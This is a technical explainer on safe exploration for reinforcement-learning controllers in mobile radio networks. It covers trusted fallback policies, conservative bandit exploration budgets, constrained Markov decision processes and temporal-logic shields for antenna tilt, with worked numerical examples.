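# Safe exploration in deployed reinforcement learning for radio networks: trusted fallback policies and decoupled updates

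## Radio network control and the cost of exploring on live users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting its behaviour. Engineers want to use it in the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the base stations, antennas and control software that connect phones to a mobile network. Operators have long relied on hand-written rules to control the RAN. A learned controller might do better because it can adapt to each cell's traffic, surroundings and neighbours, but in an operating network it has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them on paying customers.

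Safe exploration aims to limit the harm that a learning system's trial actions do to live users. A common design uses two policies, which are rules that map the observed state of the network to an action. The learner is still improving. The trusted policy, usually the operator's existing rules, already performs at a level the operator accepts, and it serves as a fallback that takes over when the learner seems likely to do harm. Some designs also use decoupled updates, in which changes to the learner are computed outside the live decision loop and installed as a separate step. Operators judge the result by key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurements such as coverage, throughput or dropped calls, and by service level agreements (SLAs), which state the performance they have promised to customers.

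### Three control tasks

How much harm a bad trial does depends a good deal on what the controller sets. Ericsson's *Online and offline Reinforcement Learning* describes control loops for which engineers have proposed reinforcement learning. These loops take a few milliseconds for choosing how to encode a transmission, several minutes for dividing capacity among services, and up to a few hours for steering an antenna.

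In link adaptation, the millisecond task, the base station picks a modulation and coding scheme (MCS) for each transmission, which fixes how densely it packs the data. *From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system with 28 schemes and time slots of 0.0625 to 1 millisecond. The phone reports the channel quality as a four-bit number, then answers each block of data with one bit for success or failure. A denser scheme carries more data but fails more often. *ARIADNE* (2026), a study of learned link adaptation, accounts for this by defining the reward as the nominal rate multiplied by the chance of successful decoding. For example, a scheme that carries 4 units and fails 10% of the time delivers 3.6, while one that carries 5 units and fails 35% of the time delivers 3.25. A wrong choice loses packets or wastes capacity. The base station resends a failed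 block, up to three times in the system that *From Simulation to Reality* describes, so a single mistake usually causes the user only a short delay.

The existing rule for this task is simple, and a learned policy could improve on it. The rule raises its estimate of signal quality after every success and lowers it after every failure, and the ratio of the two steps determines the error rate at which the estimate settles (*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, 2025). For the customary target of 10%, the step down has to be nine times the step up. You et al. point out that the error rate giving the best throughput ranges from 10% to 30%, depending on the environment. According to *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), the rule also converges slowly and so copes poorly with bursty traffic.

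Controllers that allocate resources among network slices act at intervals of minutes. A slice is a virtual network with its own performance requirements that shares physical equipment with other slices. *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management* (Garcia-Fernandez, Vera-Soto et al., 2026) describes a test network built from commercial 5G equipment with four slices: two for messages between vehicles, with a latency limit of 20 milliseconds, and two for heavy data traffic. Every five minutes, the controller reads 31 numbers, five for each slice (resources used, current quota, active users, throughput and delay) and eleven for radio conditions in the cell. It then picks one of 20 combinations of minimum quotas, which set the share of the cell's radio resource blocks that each slice can count on. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) uses a 15-minute interval, and its controller also allocates transport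 bandwidth, processors and memory.

Service degrades quickly when a quota is too small. *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN* (2025) gives the example of a session that needs five resource blocks to stay connected and drops if it gets four. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues divided capacity in fixed proportion to traffic volume, one vehicle slice had frequent and severe latency breaches once its users rose from 12 to 18. An equal split kept latency low in the vehicle slices, but only by reserving far more capacity for them than they used.

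Antenna downtilt, the angle at which the beam points below the horizon, changes over hours, and operators can adjust it remotely. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off. A shallow tilt covers a wide area with a weaker signal and less capacity, while a steep tilt concentrates the signal and serves more users nearby but can leave a coverage hole further out, where some phones receive no usable signal. Tilt also affects interference in neighbouring cells. The controller observes the current tilt and KPIs for coverage, capacity and interference, then makes the tilt steeper or shallower or leaves it unchanged.

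The possible gains are large. In *Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations*, Benzaghta, Geraci and colleagues (2025) tuned antenna tilts and beam widths on a model of a production network in London. They more than doubled the data rates of the worst-served 10% of users, compared with a standard reference configuration. Because the search ran on a model, the result doesn't show how much users' service would have suffered if it had run on the real antennas.

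Slow tasks are awkward for a learner because an error lasts until the next decision, which for tilt may be half a working day, and data arrive just as slowly. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) notes that the physical network yields only one training sample per tilt interval. A cell that changes its tilt every four hours therefore produces six samples a day, while a link-adaptation controller with one-millisecond slots can produce a thousand in a second.

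### Reinforcement learning on one antenna

A single cell's tilt is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The state is what the controller observes. In the formulation of Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, it consists of four numbers between 0 and 1: the tilt and three risk scores, for coverage, capacity and quality, the last of which reflects interference. A high score is bad. The action is a step of −1, 0 or +1 in the tilt. The reward is a single number that grades the outcome:

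r = −log(1 + cov² + cap² + qual²)

Suppose the scores are 0.2 for coverage, 0.3 for capacity and 0.4 for quality, which gives a reward of −0.255 with natural logarithms. The controller then steepens the beam. Capacity and quality both improve to 0.2, but phones at the edge of the cell lose their signal and the coverage score rises to 0.6. The reward falls to −0.365 despite the two improvements, because squaring the scores makes one large problem count for more than several small ones.

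A policy π gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. The operator's tilt rules and the learner are both policies. Comparing them over time requires a value function, which gives the expected total reward from following a policy from a given state onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the same total when the controller first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Vannella and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Aumayr and colleagues set it to zero, so only the immediate result of each tilt change counts.

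Q-learning, a widely used method, corrects its estimate of Q after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for steepening the beam was −2.0, the reward was −0.365, and the best estimate in the new state is −1.5. With γ at 0.9, the observed step gives a target value of −0.365 − 1.35 = −1.715. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the old estimate a tenth of the way to that target, to about −1.97. Because KPI readings vary continuously, practical systems replace the table of Q values with a neural network, and the method is then called a deep Q-network.

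Now suppose the estimate for leaving the tilt alone is −1.8. A controller that always takes the action with the highest estimate will leave the tilt alone, and if −1.97 is too low for the steeper beam, it will never learn that. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn its effect, even though another currently looks better. The usual method is a crude one, which is to pick an action at random with some small probability. A bad pick might lose a few points in a computer game, but on an antenna it can leave a street without coverage until the next adjustment.

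The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy methods, which learn from actions chosen by the current policy, from off-policy methods, which can also reuse data produced by another policy. An on-policy tilt controller needs new trials on the antenna after each policy revision. An off-policy controller, such as one using Q-learning, can learn from the operator's logs of years of rule-based control. But those logs contain little data on actions that depart from the rules. If the rules never steepened the beam in a particular state, the logs can't show what would have happened.

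### Why simulation does not finish the job

Most training for radio networks happens in simulators, where the learner's mistakes harm nobody. *MORPH* (2026) lists retransmissions, the overhead of control signals and processing delays among the effects that custom simulators tend to omit, and links these omissions to poor performance after deployment. In link adaptation, You and colleagues observe that earlier studies assumed instant feedback and treated a failed block as lost, whereas a real base station resends it while several other transmissions are still awaiting feedback. A digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular network that takes in measurements from it, narrows the gap between simulation and the real network but can contain errors when the data arrive corrupted or out of sync.

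Lu and colleagues define the resulting gap in terms of J(π), the expected discounted reward of a policy π in the physical network. The gap is J of the best policy for the physical network minus J of the policy that was best in the simulator, so it cannot be negative. Since nobody knows the best policy for a physical network, researchers in practice compare against the strongest controller they have.

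Liu, Choi and Han (2022), in *Atlas*, measured the differences between a simulator and a small real network running the same service. They connected one smartphone to a software-based base station and matched the simulator to this setup in spectrum, bandwidth, distance and traffic. In the real network, average application latency was 25.2% higher, uplink throughput was 11.8% lower, downlink throughput was 3.9% lower, and uplink packets failed more than twice as often. The latency gap grew with traffic and varied with the resource configuration, so a single correction factor would not remove it. The real network was a prototype running open-source code, and the researchers name the code's incompleteness as a possible cause of the differences. A commercial network might differ from its simulator by more or less. The study's figures also don't measure how much reward a policy would lose because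 of these differences in KPIs.

Even an exact simulator would go out of date. Ericsson's *Accelerating reinforcement learning for intent-based RAN optimization* notes that radio conditions drift and operators change their goals, and a policy trained for one goal may be wrong for the next.

Some controllers can be trained without live users. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained theirs on measurements from a test network instead of a simulator. They measured each of their 20 quota combinations for three hours under each of two traffic loads, 120 hours in all, trained the controller on the 1,440 recorded samples and then stopped updating it. In a six-hour run that alternated between the same two loads, 90% of the five-minute average delays were at or below 17.44 milliseconds for one vehicle slice and 19.79 for the other, within the limit of 20. But this test had only 20 possible actions,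 two known loads and no customers. A controller for thousands of cells cannot try every action under all future traffic conditions in advance, which is the argument for letting it keep learning after deployment.

### The early deficit

A learner that starts from scratch in a live network will probably do worse, at least at first, than the rules it is meant to replace, because those rules embody what engineers already know about the network. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization with Mixture Datasets*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues, describes the learner's early exploration as almost random.

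In the tilt simulations of Vannella and colleagues, a half-trained learner performed clearly worse than the existing rules, which an operator had used in a real network. Averaged over 21 simulated cells, the rules earned a reward of −0.219, while a deep Q-network stopped after 500 training steps, before it had converged, earned −0.327. Random tilt changes earned −0.562 and the best policy the researchers found earned −0.141, so the learner had covered more than half the distance from random to best. Aumayr and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulator, where the unrestricted learner's early losses were most pronounced in coverage.

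On the physical OnSlicing testbed, Liu and colleagues let a learner manage network slices with only a fixed penalty to discourage violations of service-level agreements (SLAs). The learner's violation rate exceeded 30% at times, while the rule-based policy had no violations. The learner did worse than the rule-based policy on both violations and resource use for about 20 epochs of 1,000 decisions each. The testbed allowed five seconds per decision instead of the intended 15 minutes. At the intended pace, 20,000 decisions would take about 208 days unless many cells pooled their experience. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem on the Atlas prototype, where most of the configurations tried by two existing online methods fell short of the required service quality.

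These results all come from simulators and laboratories, and the size of the deficit depends on how the learner starts. A learner that first imitates the rules begins roughly level with them. Ericsson nevertheless describes exploration in live networks as typically too risky to be of practical value, though it says that traffic sold without performance guarantees can tolerate it.

### Three meanings of "safe"

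Researchers define safe exploration in different ways. Aumayr and colleagues call a controller safe if it performs at least as well as a trusted policy π_b that the operator already accepts, or J(π) ≥ J(π_b). This definition suits operators because they do not have to specify acceptable performance; their existing rules already embody it. However, if the trusted policy performs poorly, a controller can also perform poorly and still count as safe.

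Safety can also mean keeping an average cost within a limit, as Liu and colleagues do in OnSlicing. They define cost as the fraction by which a slice misses its target, so a video service that needs 30 frames per second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over a day must not exceed 0.05. Theorists call a problem with this kind of limit a constrained Markov decision process. Lu and colleagues warn that the standard training methods for such problems meet the limit only in expectation and only once training has converged. Policies from earlier in training may exceed the limit, and users would be exposed to them during live learning.

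The strictest meaning is that the network never enters a forbidden state: for every time t, the state s_t lies outside some set F. Averages play no part. To enforce this, engineers place a shield between learner and network, a component that checks each proposed action and may replace it. The shield needs some way of telling in advance which actions lead into F, and that usually requires a model of the network. (Shields can enforce the other two meanings as well, and Aumayr and colleagues use theirs to compare the learner with the rules.)

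In an invented example, the KPI for one cell is the percentage of users without coverage in each four-hour period of a day. The operator wants the daily average at or below 5% and forbids any period above 10%. A day can meet either limit while breaking the other.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
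| Controller A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 3.7 |
| Controller B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Controller A outperforms the trusted policy over the day and stays well within the average limit, but it enters the forbidden range in the last period. Controller B never comes near that range and stays within the average limit, but it performs worse than the trusted policy. If the operator tightened the average limit to 3.5%, controller A and the trusted policy would both violate it, though controller A would still perform better.

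The period of comparison matters as much as the definition. Controller A is worse than the trusted policy in the evening, when it leaves three times as many users without a signal, but its better results in the other five periods offset this over the day. A formal guarantee of the first kind has to specify which comparison it covers, because a good daily average does not help users who cannot make a call in the evening.

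## Theory: how much a learner may explore beside a trusted policy

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, compared the learner with the trusted policy over the whole period since learning began, and required the guarantee to hold at every moment. Their example was a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time. An operator testing tilt settings on a live antenna is in much the same position. Theorists call learning under this kind of constraint conservative exploration.

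Wu and colleagues worked with a multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. The controller repeatedly picks one of several actions, and each pick earns a random reward around a mean that is fixed but unknown. Nothing carries over from one round to the next. One of the actions is the trusted policy, with mean reward μ_b. If a_i is the action in round i and μ(a_i) is its mean reward, the constraint is

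μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ_b t, for every t

Here α is the fraction of the trusted policy's reward the operator is willing to lose. The probability that the constraint holds in every round must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the operator also chooses. The sum uses mean rewards, not the rewards actually received, so bad luck alone doesn't break the constraint.

### The exploration budget

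Suppose α is 0.05 and the trusted policy earns a known, constant reward of 100 an hour. The controller must then average at least 95 an hour, counted from the start. Every hour on the trusted policy earns 5 more than that, and the surplus accumulates as a budget for exploration. An exploratory hour that earns nothing uses up 95, so 19 trusted hours pay for it: the total after 20 hours is 1,900, exactly 95 an hour. If the operator knows that a trial will earn at least 60, the trial uses up at most 35, and seven trusted hours are enough. In general, a trial that earns at least x needs

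n = [(1 − α) μ_b − x] / (α μ_b)

trusted hours beforehand, rounded up.

The controller uses the same sum to decide when to pause exploration. Before each hour, it subtracts the largest possible loss from the budget, and if the result is negative, it runs the trusted policy instead. In this invented run, every trial earns at least 60, and the controller learns what a trial earned as soon as the hour ends.

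| Hours | In control | Reward per hour | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Trusted policy | 100 | 35 |
| 8 | Learner | 80 | 20 |
| 9–11 | Trusted policy | 100 | 35 |
| 12 | Learner | 60 | 0 |
| 13–19 | Trusted policy | 100 | 35 |
| 20 | Learner | 110 | 50 |
| 21 | Learner | 90 | 45 |

The mediocre trial in hour 8 leads to a three-hour pause, and the poor one in hour 12 to a seven-hour pause. No pause follows hour 20, because the learner did better than the trusted policy and added to the budget. Once the learner is certain to earn at least 95 an hour, its trials use none of the budget and the pauses stop.

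The sum counts decisions, so the time required depends on how often the controller makes one. At one decision per millisecond, 19 decisions on the trusted policy take 19 milliseconds. An antenna that changes its tilt every four hours needs 76 hours, just over three days, to offset a single trial that may yield no reward.

### Conservative UCB, step by step

The example simply assumed that a trial earns at least 60. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works such figures out from data. It builds on a standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, and goes through four steps in each round:

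1. For every action, compute the average reward so far and a margin of error on either side. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials.
2. Propose the action whose interval reaches highest. Such an action is either good or little tried, so the method explores without picking at random.
3. Value the proposed action, and every action taken in the past, at the lower end of its interval, and add up these values.
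4. If the total is at least (1 − α) μ_b t, take the proposed action. Otherwise, fall back to the trusted policy.

Rewards in this setting are never negative, so an untried action has a lower end of zero, and the algorithm counts its first trial as a loss of the full 95. Later trials of the same action may raise the lower end, and the algorithm then also revalues the earlier ones. A trial first counted as a loss of 95 may eventually count as a loss of 20, which frees 75 for further exploration.

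The constraint holds as long as all the intervals contain the true means, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ for each learner. With δ at 0.001, an operator running separate learners in 1,000 cells could see up to one violation on average.

A cell's best tilt depends on its traffic, which a plain bandit ignores. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, let conditions vary from round to round. They describe each action by a list of features, which for an antenna might include the tilt, the load and the hour of the day. They assume the mean reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights, so a trial at noon also gives some information about the evening. Their algorithm keeps the set of weightings that fit the data. It proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weighting in the set, then checks the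 running total under the least favourable one.

In simulations with 100 actions, where the trusted policy was the tenth best, this algorithm never broke the constraint. Its unconstrained counterpart broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. But the proof assumes that the weighted sum is a correct description. A coverage hole that opens abruptly at some tilt would not fit this description, and the true behaviour could then lie outside the set of weightings that the algorithm checks.

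### The price of the constraint

Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the total reward that the best action would have earned minus the total that the learner's actions earn. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret of unconstrained UCB after n rounds with K alternatives to the trusted policy is at most of the order √(nKL), where L grows only logarithmically or slower with n. For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the order

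√(nKL) + KL/(αμ_b)

The constraint adds the second term. Halving α doubles this term, but over a long run it becomes small relative to the first. A cruder scheme, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, runs the trusted policy until the surplus covers the most that UCB could lose, then runs UCB without restriction. This multiplies the first term by 1/(αμ_b), which is 40 if α is 0.05 and μ_b is 0.5.

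Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting the constraint has worst-case regret of at least order K/(αμ_b), even if the constraint applies only in the last round. The constraint adds less regret when the trusted policy is close to the best, because falling back to it then loses little reward. In the linear setting, Kazerouni and colleagues show that their algorithm falls back to the trusted policy only a finite number of times however long it runs, so the added regret stays constant.

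In practice, much of the extra regret caused by the constraint comes from not knowing the budget exactly. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget, and its regret was almost the same as without the constraint. The ordinary version did much worse because its cautious estimates of past rewards kept it on the trusted policy far longer than necessary. They changed the algorithm in two ways. It adds up the rewards it has received, minus a margin for chance, instead of valuing every past action at its lower bound. When the most promising action fails the check, it takes the most promising one that passes. With ten actions, α at 0.05 and a million rounds, the two changes together cut regret by more than 51% on the least favourable of 70 test problems.

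Never exploring usually leads to even more regret than exploring under a constraint. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies problems where the only feedback is which of two options is better. In one of its experiments, the constrained learner had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one, and always choosing the trusted option led to 3.5 times the regret of the constrained learner. In another, these factors were 2.69 and 2.47. The problems were synthetic, so the factors for a radio network could be quite different.

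### When actions change the state

In a bandit, the controller can end a bad trial by switching back to the trusted policy, but in full reinforcement learning an action also changes the state, so its effects may continue after the switch. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a state from which even the trusted policy does badly.

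Suppose a learner has moved an antenna five degrees from its usual tilt, and each decision can move it by one degree. After fallback, the trusted policy needs five decisions to return the antenna to its usual tilt. If the first four earn 80 each instead of 100, they use up a budget of 60 instead of adding 20 to it. Restoring the 60 takes 12 normal decisions, or two days at four-hour intervals. A controller that checks only the next step would not have reserved this budget for the return.

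Even stating the constraint is harder here. Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies that the learner actually ran and compare its expected total reward with the trusted policy's, both from the same starting state. Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards would leave out the transition after each change of policy. If the constraint compared the rewards actually received, even the best possible policy could fall behind through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time. The controller also can't use an average over every way the learning might have gone, because it observes only one run.

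The CUCRL2 algorithm works in episodes. At the start of each, it estimates rewards and transition probabilities, with margins of error, from all the data so far, including data from the trusted policy. It finds the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable values within those margins, then evaluates that policy under the least favourable ones. It adds this low estimate to the low estimates for earlier episodes and subtracts an allowance for each change of policy, since a new policy may start in a state that doesn't suit it. If the total meets the constraint, the new policy runs for the whole episode; otherwise the trusted policy does. Each episode can be at most one step longer than the one before it, so the check can cover the longest possible episode.

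Regret grows with the square root of time, as it does without the constraint. The bound on time spent on the trusted policy does too, whereas the linear bandit needed only a finite number of fallbacks. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so the learner cannot get stuck in any state.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The trusted ordering rule earned 0.565 per step and the best possible rule earned 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps each, CUCRL2 always met the constraint, while the unconstrained version often broke it during the first 15,000 steps. On an antenna with one decision every four hours, 70,000 steps would take 32 years. Practical tilt control therefore needs methods that learn from far fewer live decisions, but most such methods lack comparable proofs.

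### What a running total permits

A guarantee on the running total does not protect any particular hour. In the earlier example, 30 days on the trusted policy build up a budget of 3,600, enough for the cell to earn nothing for 37 consecutive hours. No operator would accept that, even though the total stays above 95%.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets a floor on the expected reward of every episode, so a surplus from earlier episodes cannot offset a bad one. If an episode is a day and the floor is 2,280 out of the usual 2,400, one hour at zero would be acceptable but two would not. At each step, the paper's algorithm, StepMix, chooses at random between the trusted policy's action and an optimistic policy's action, with a probability that keeps a low estimate of the episode's reward above the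 floor. Regret has the same order as without the constraint, plus a constant term that rises steeply as the floor approaches the trusted policy's own reward. Because the floor applies to expected reward, an unlucky draw can still put two bad hours into one day.

A stricter rule applies the floor to each decision. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have a mean reward of at least (1 − α) times that of the trusted action. In the hourly example, the learner could try only actions that it can already show to earn at least 95. It has to start with small departures from the trusted policy and may never reach a much better setting if a poor one lies in between. The method in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) avoids early trials by learning from the trusted policy's logs until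 it estimates that a new policy would do better.

Operators can also loosen the rule by checking the total only periodically, as in Garcelon and colleagues' bandit study. If the check comes once a day, the learner can explore in the first hour, earn nothing, and leave the remaining 23 hours to the trusted policy. The day's total is 2,300, still above the required 2,280. Relying on the surplus that the trusted policy will earn later speeds up learning, but users get poor service before the operator has built up any budget.

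### Constrained Markov decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process, such as the slicing problem in OnSlicing, each step has a cost c as well as a reward. The controller looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward, J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Li and colleagues note that conservative exploration is a special case, in which the cost is the shortfall against the trusted policy.

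The usual approach turns the limit into a penalty. It replaces the two quantities by one, the Lagrangian:

J_r(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d]

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The learner improves its policy at the current price, measures the cost, and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [measured cost − d])

with η as the step size. Costs above the limit raise λ and costs below it lower λ. A fixed penalty, like the one that failed to prevent SLA violations on the OnSlicing testbed, amounts to choosing λ in advance and leaving it there.

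An invented example shows why this offers little protection during learning. A network slice has two possible quotas. The lean one earns a reward of 0.90 with a cost of 0.15 a day, the generous one earns 0.80 with a cost of 0.01, and the cost limit is 0.05 a day. λ starts at zero, and the lean quota scores better until λ reaches about 0.71. With η at 2, each lean day raises λ by 0.2, so the controller runs the lean quota for four days at three times the permitted cost before it switches. Each generous day then lowers λ by 0.08, and after two of them the controller returns to the lean quota. From then on, it alternates one lean day with two or three generous ones.

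The long-run average cost settles at exactly 0.05, but the first four days broke the limit, and so does every later lean day. The multiplier responds only to costs users have already borne, and it takes time to reach the right level. A larger η shortens the first breach but makes the later swings wider. The controller in this example also knew both quotas' rewards and costs from the start, whereas a real learner must estimate them by running each quota, and its estimates are least accurate at the beginning.

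Some algorithms learn in a constrained Markov decision process without any violation, with high probability, but they start from a trusted policy. The two that Li and colleagues describe begin with a known safe policy and choose only among policies they estimate to be safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) randomly mixes exploration episodes with episodes on the baseline policy. The protection comes from the trusted policy and the cautious estimates, which a multiplier alone doesn't provide.

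### The assumptions in a radio network

Most of these proofs assume stationary conditions, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. Regular daily cycles can satisfy this assumption if the state includes the time and the load. A new office block or a change in the neighbouring network violates it, and old measurements then give narrow margins of error around an outdated value. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, call such changes one of the two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice.

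Wu and colleagues also analysed the opposite extreme, where rewards may change arbitrarily, except that the trusted policy's reward must stay constant. The constraint can still hold, but the term it adds to their bound rises from the order of 1/(αμ_b) to its square, or from 40 to 1,600 with the earlier figures. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected loss against a fixed baseline to logarithmic growth, but it relies on baseline data that cover every available action. An operator's tilt rules do not produce such data because they always choose the same action under the same conditions.

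The trusted policy's performance is easier to estimate, because operators have years of records. Having to estimate it raises one constant in Wu and colleagues' regret bound from 6 to 7. But uncertainty slows exploration. Suppose the trusted reward is between 97 and 103 an hour. A cautious controller credits each trusted hour with 5% of 97 and measures each trial against 95% of 103, so a trial that earns at least 60 needs eight trusted hours, compared with seven if the reward is known to be 100. If the range is 80 to 120, it needs 14. Records can narrow the range for an ordinary Tuesday, but they may be of little use during a street festival, and nobody can observe what the trusted policy would have earned in an hour when the learner was in control.

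The reward also needs a meaningful zero, since the constraint is a percentage. In the tilt simulations of Vannella and colleagues, the rules earned −0.219, and 95% of that is −0.208, so the constraint would require the learner to beat the rules from the start. Adding a constant to every reward can make these values positive, but whether a policy meets the constraint then depends on the constant. With 2 added, the half-trained learner falls just below the 95% line, while with 10 added, even random tilt changes stay above it indefinitely. An operator should therefore apply α to a quantity such as delivered traffic, for which 5% has a clear meaning.

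Another condition is that the bandit algorithms receive each round's reward before choosing the next action. Lu and colleagues list delayed and aggregated measurements among the practical difficulties a controller faces. If hourly results arrive three hours late, the controller has to budget for the worst case of every trial whose result is pending. A trial that earned 90 used only 5 of the budget, but the other 30 set aside for it remain unavailable until the result arrives. Three trials in a row would need a budget of 105 in advance, which takes 21 trusted hours to accumulate.

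The assumption that fits worst is that cells don't affect one another. Suppose four neighbouring cells each earn a reward of 100, and a learner tilts one antenna so that its own cell drops to 98 while interference reduces the other three to 90 each. The learner's own cell has lost 2%, well within the limit, but the group has lost 8%. If each cell has its own learner, exploration in one cell also changes conditions in the others, so no learner's environment is stationary.

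*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies agents that cooperate to maximise the reward of the whole network while meeting a minimum reward at every step. Each agent still faces its own local problem, and strong interference makes a radio network hard to divide this way. An operator could instead treat a group of cells as one controller with one budget, but the controller would have many more actions to choose from. Seven antennas with three possible moves each have 2,187 combinations, and the worst-case penalty in the bandit bound is proportional to the number of alternatives. It is simpler to keep neighbouring cells on the trusted policy while one explores, provided that the budget counts the reward of the whole neighbourhood.

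### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

All these methods start from a policy that somebody already trusts, and no algorithm could remove that need. Two networks may have behaved identically so far but differ in how they would respond to a steeper tilt that nobody has yet tried in a certain state. The tilt would improve service in the first network and cut off a hospital in the second. A learner with the same data from both must treat them alike. If it tries the tilt, it cuts off the hospital in the second network, and if it never does, it misses the improvement in the first. More data on other actions won't help unless something connects their effects to those of the steeper tilt.

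A learner with no prior knowledge can't rule out harm even in its first decision, because any action might be the harmful one. A trusted policy gives it at least one acceptable action in the states that policy normally visits, but no information about other states. The exploration budget allows some bad outcomes but limits the total harm, which works when the harm is temporary and the reward measures it properly. An antenna can return to its old tilt within a day or so, but this doesn't undo the harm from an emergency call that failed in the meantime.

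To rule out a bad state entirely, the controller needs information about actions it has not tried. This can be a model of the network or an assumption that similar settings give similar results, such as a limit on how much one degree of tilt can change coverage. The strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate that model or assumption is.

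## Theory: proofs over a model of the network or a learned safe region

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when, to block actions that nobody has tried. For radio networks, researchers have supplied this knowledge in two forms. One is a finite model of the network, which software searches for paths to a forbidden state. The other is a safe region, the set of configurations in which the network meets its specification. The controller learns this region by working outwards from settings already known to be safe.

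### A tilt requirement in temporal logic

*Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar et al., 2021) presents an Ericsson method called symbolic reinforcement learning. The operator writes the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. An LTL formula combines facts such as "coverage is low" using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators for time, including □ (always), ◇ (at some point) and ◯ (at the next step).

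Take the earlier requirement that no four-hour period may leave more than 10% of a cell's users without coverage. If covLow is true whenever the share exceeds 10%, the requirement becomes

□ ¬covLow

or "at every step, coverage is not low". An operator who could accept one bad period but not two in a row would write □ ¬(covLow ∧ ◯covLow).

The method then takes five steps:

1. Train a learner in a simulator and record every transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
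2. Keep a small set of features that matches the formula, and sort their values into bins. This gives a finite model with a probability for each move from one state to another under each action.
3. Translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the states in order and registers when they break the requirement. For the two-in-a-row formula, it also has to remember whether the last period was bad.
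4. Combine the model with the automaton and search for all paths that break the requirement.
5. While the learner runs, block any action that has a 10% probability of leading to such a path.

Dropping features keeps the search manageable. The full state contains 15 to 45 KPI readings. With five bins per feature, three features give 125 states, but 15 would give about 30 billion.

Suppose the model tracks the tilt and whether coverage is good, fair or low. The antenna is at 6° with good coverage, and the learner proposes 7°. In the 50 such moves on record, coverage stayed good 40 times and became fair 10 times. It never dropped straight to low, so a check of the next step alone would allow the action. The model checker also accounts for later steps. From 7° with fair coverage, even the best next action led to low coverage 60% of the time, while from 7° with good coverage the controller could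 always avoid low coverage. The proposed move therefore has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance of ending in a violation. The shield blocks it, and the learner has to keep the current tilt or make it shallower.

### What the proof covers

Model checking finds every violating path in the model, but the model may be wrong. If 8 of the 50 moves had ended in fair coverage instead of 10, the calculated risk would be 9.6% and the shield would allow the move. A 95% confidence interval for 8 in 50 runs from 7% to 29%, so the true risk could be anywhere from 4% to 17%, and 50 trials are too few to tell whether it is above the limit. Nikou and colleagues leave guarantees that account for this uncertainty to future work.

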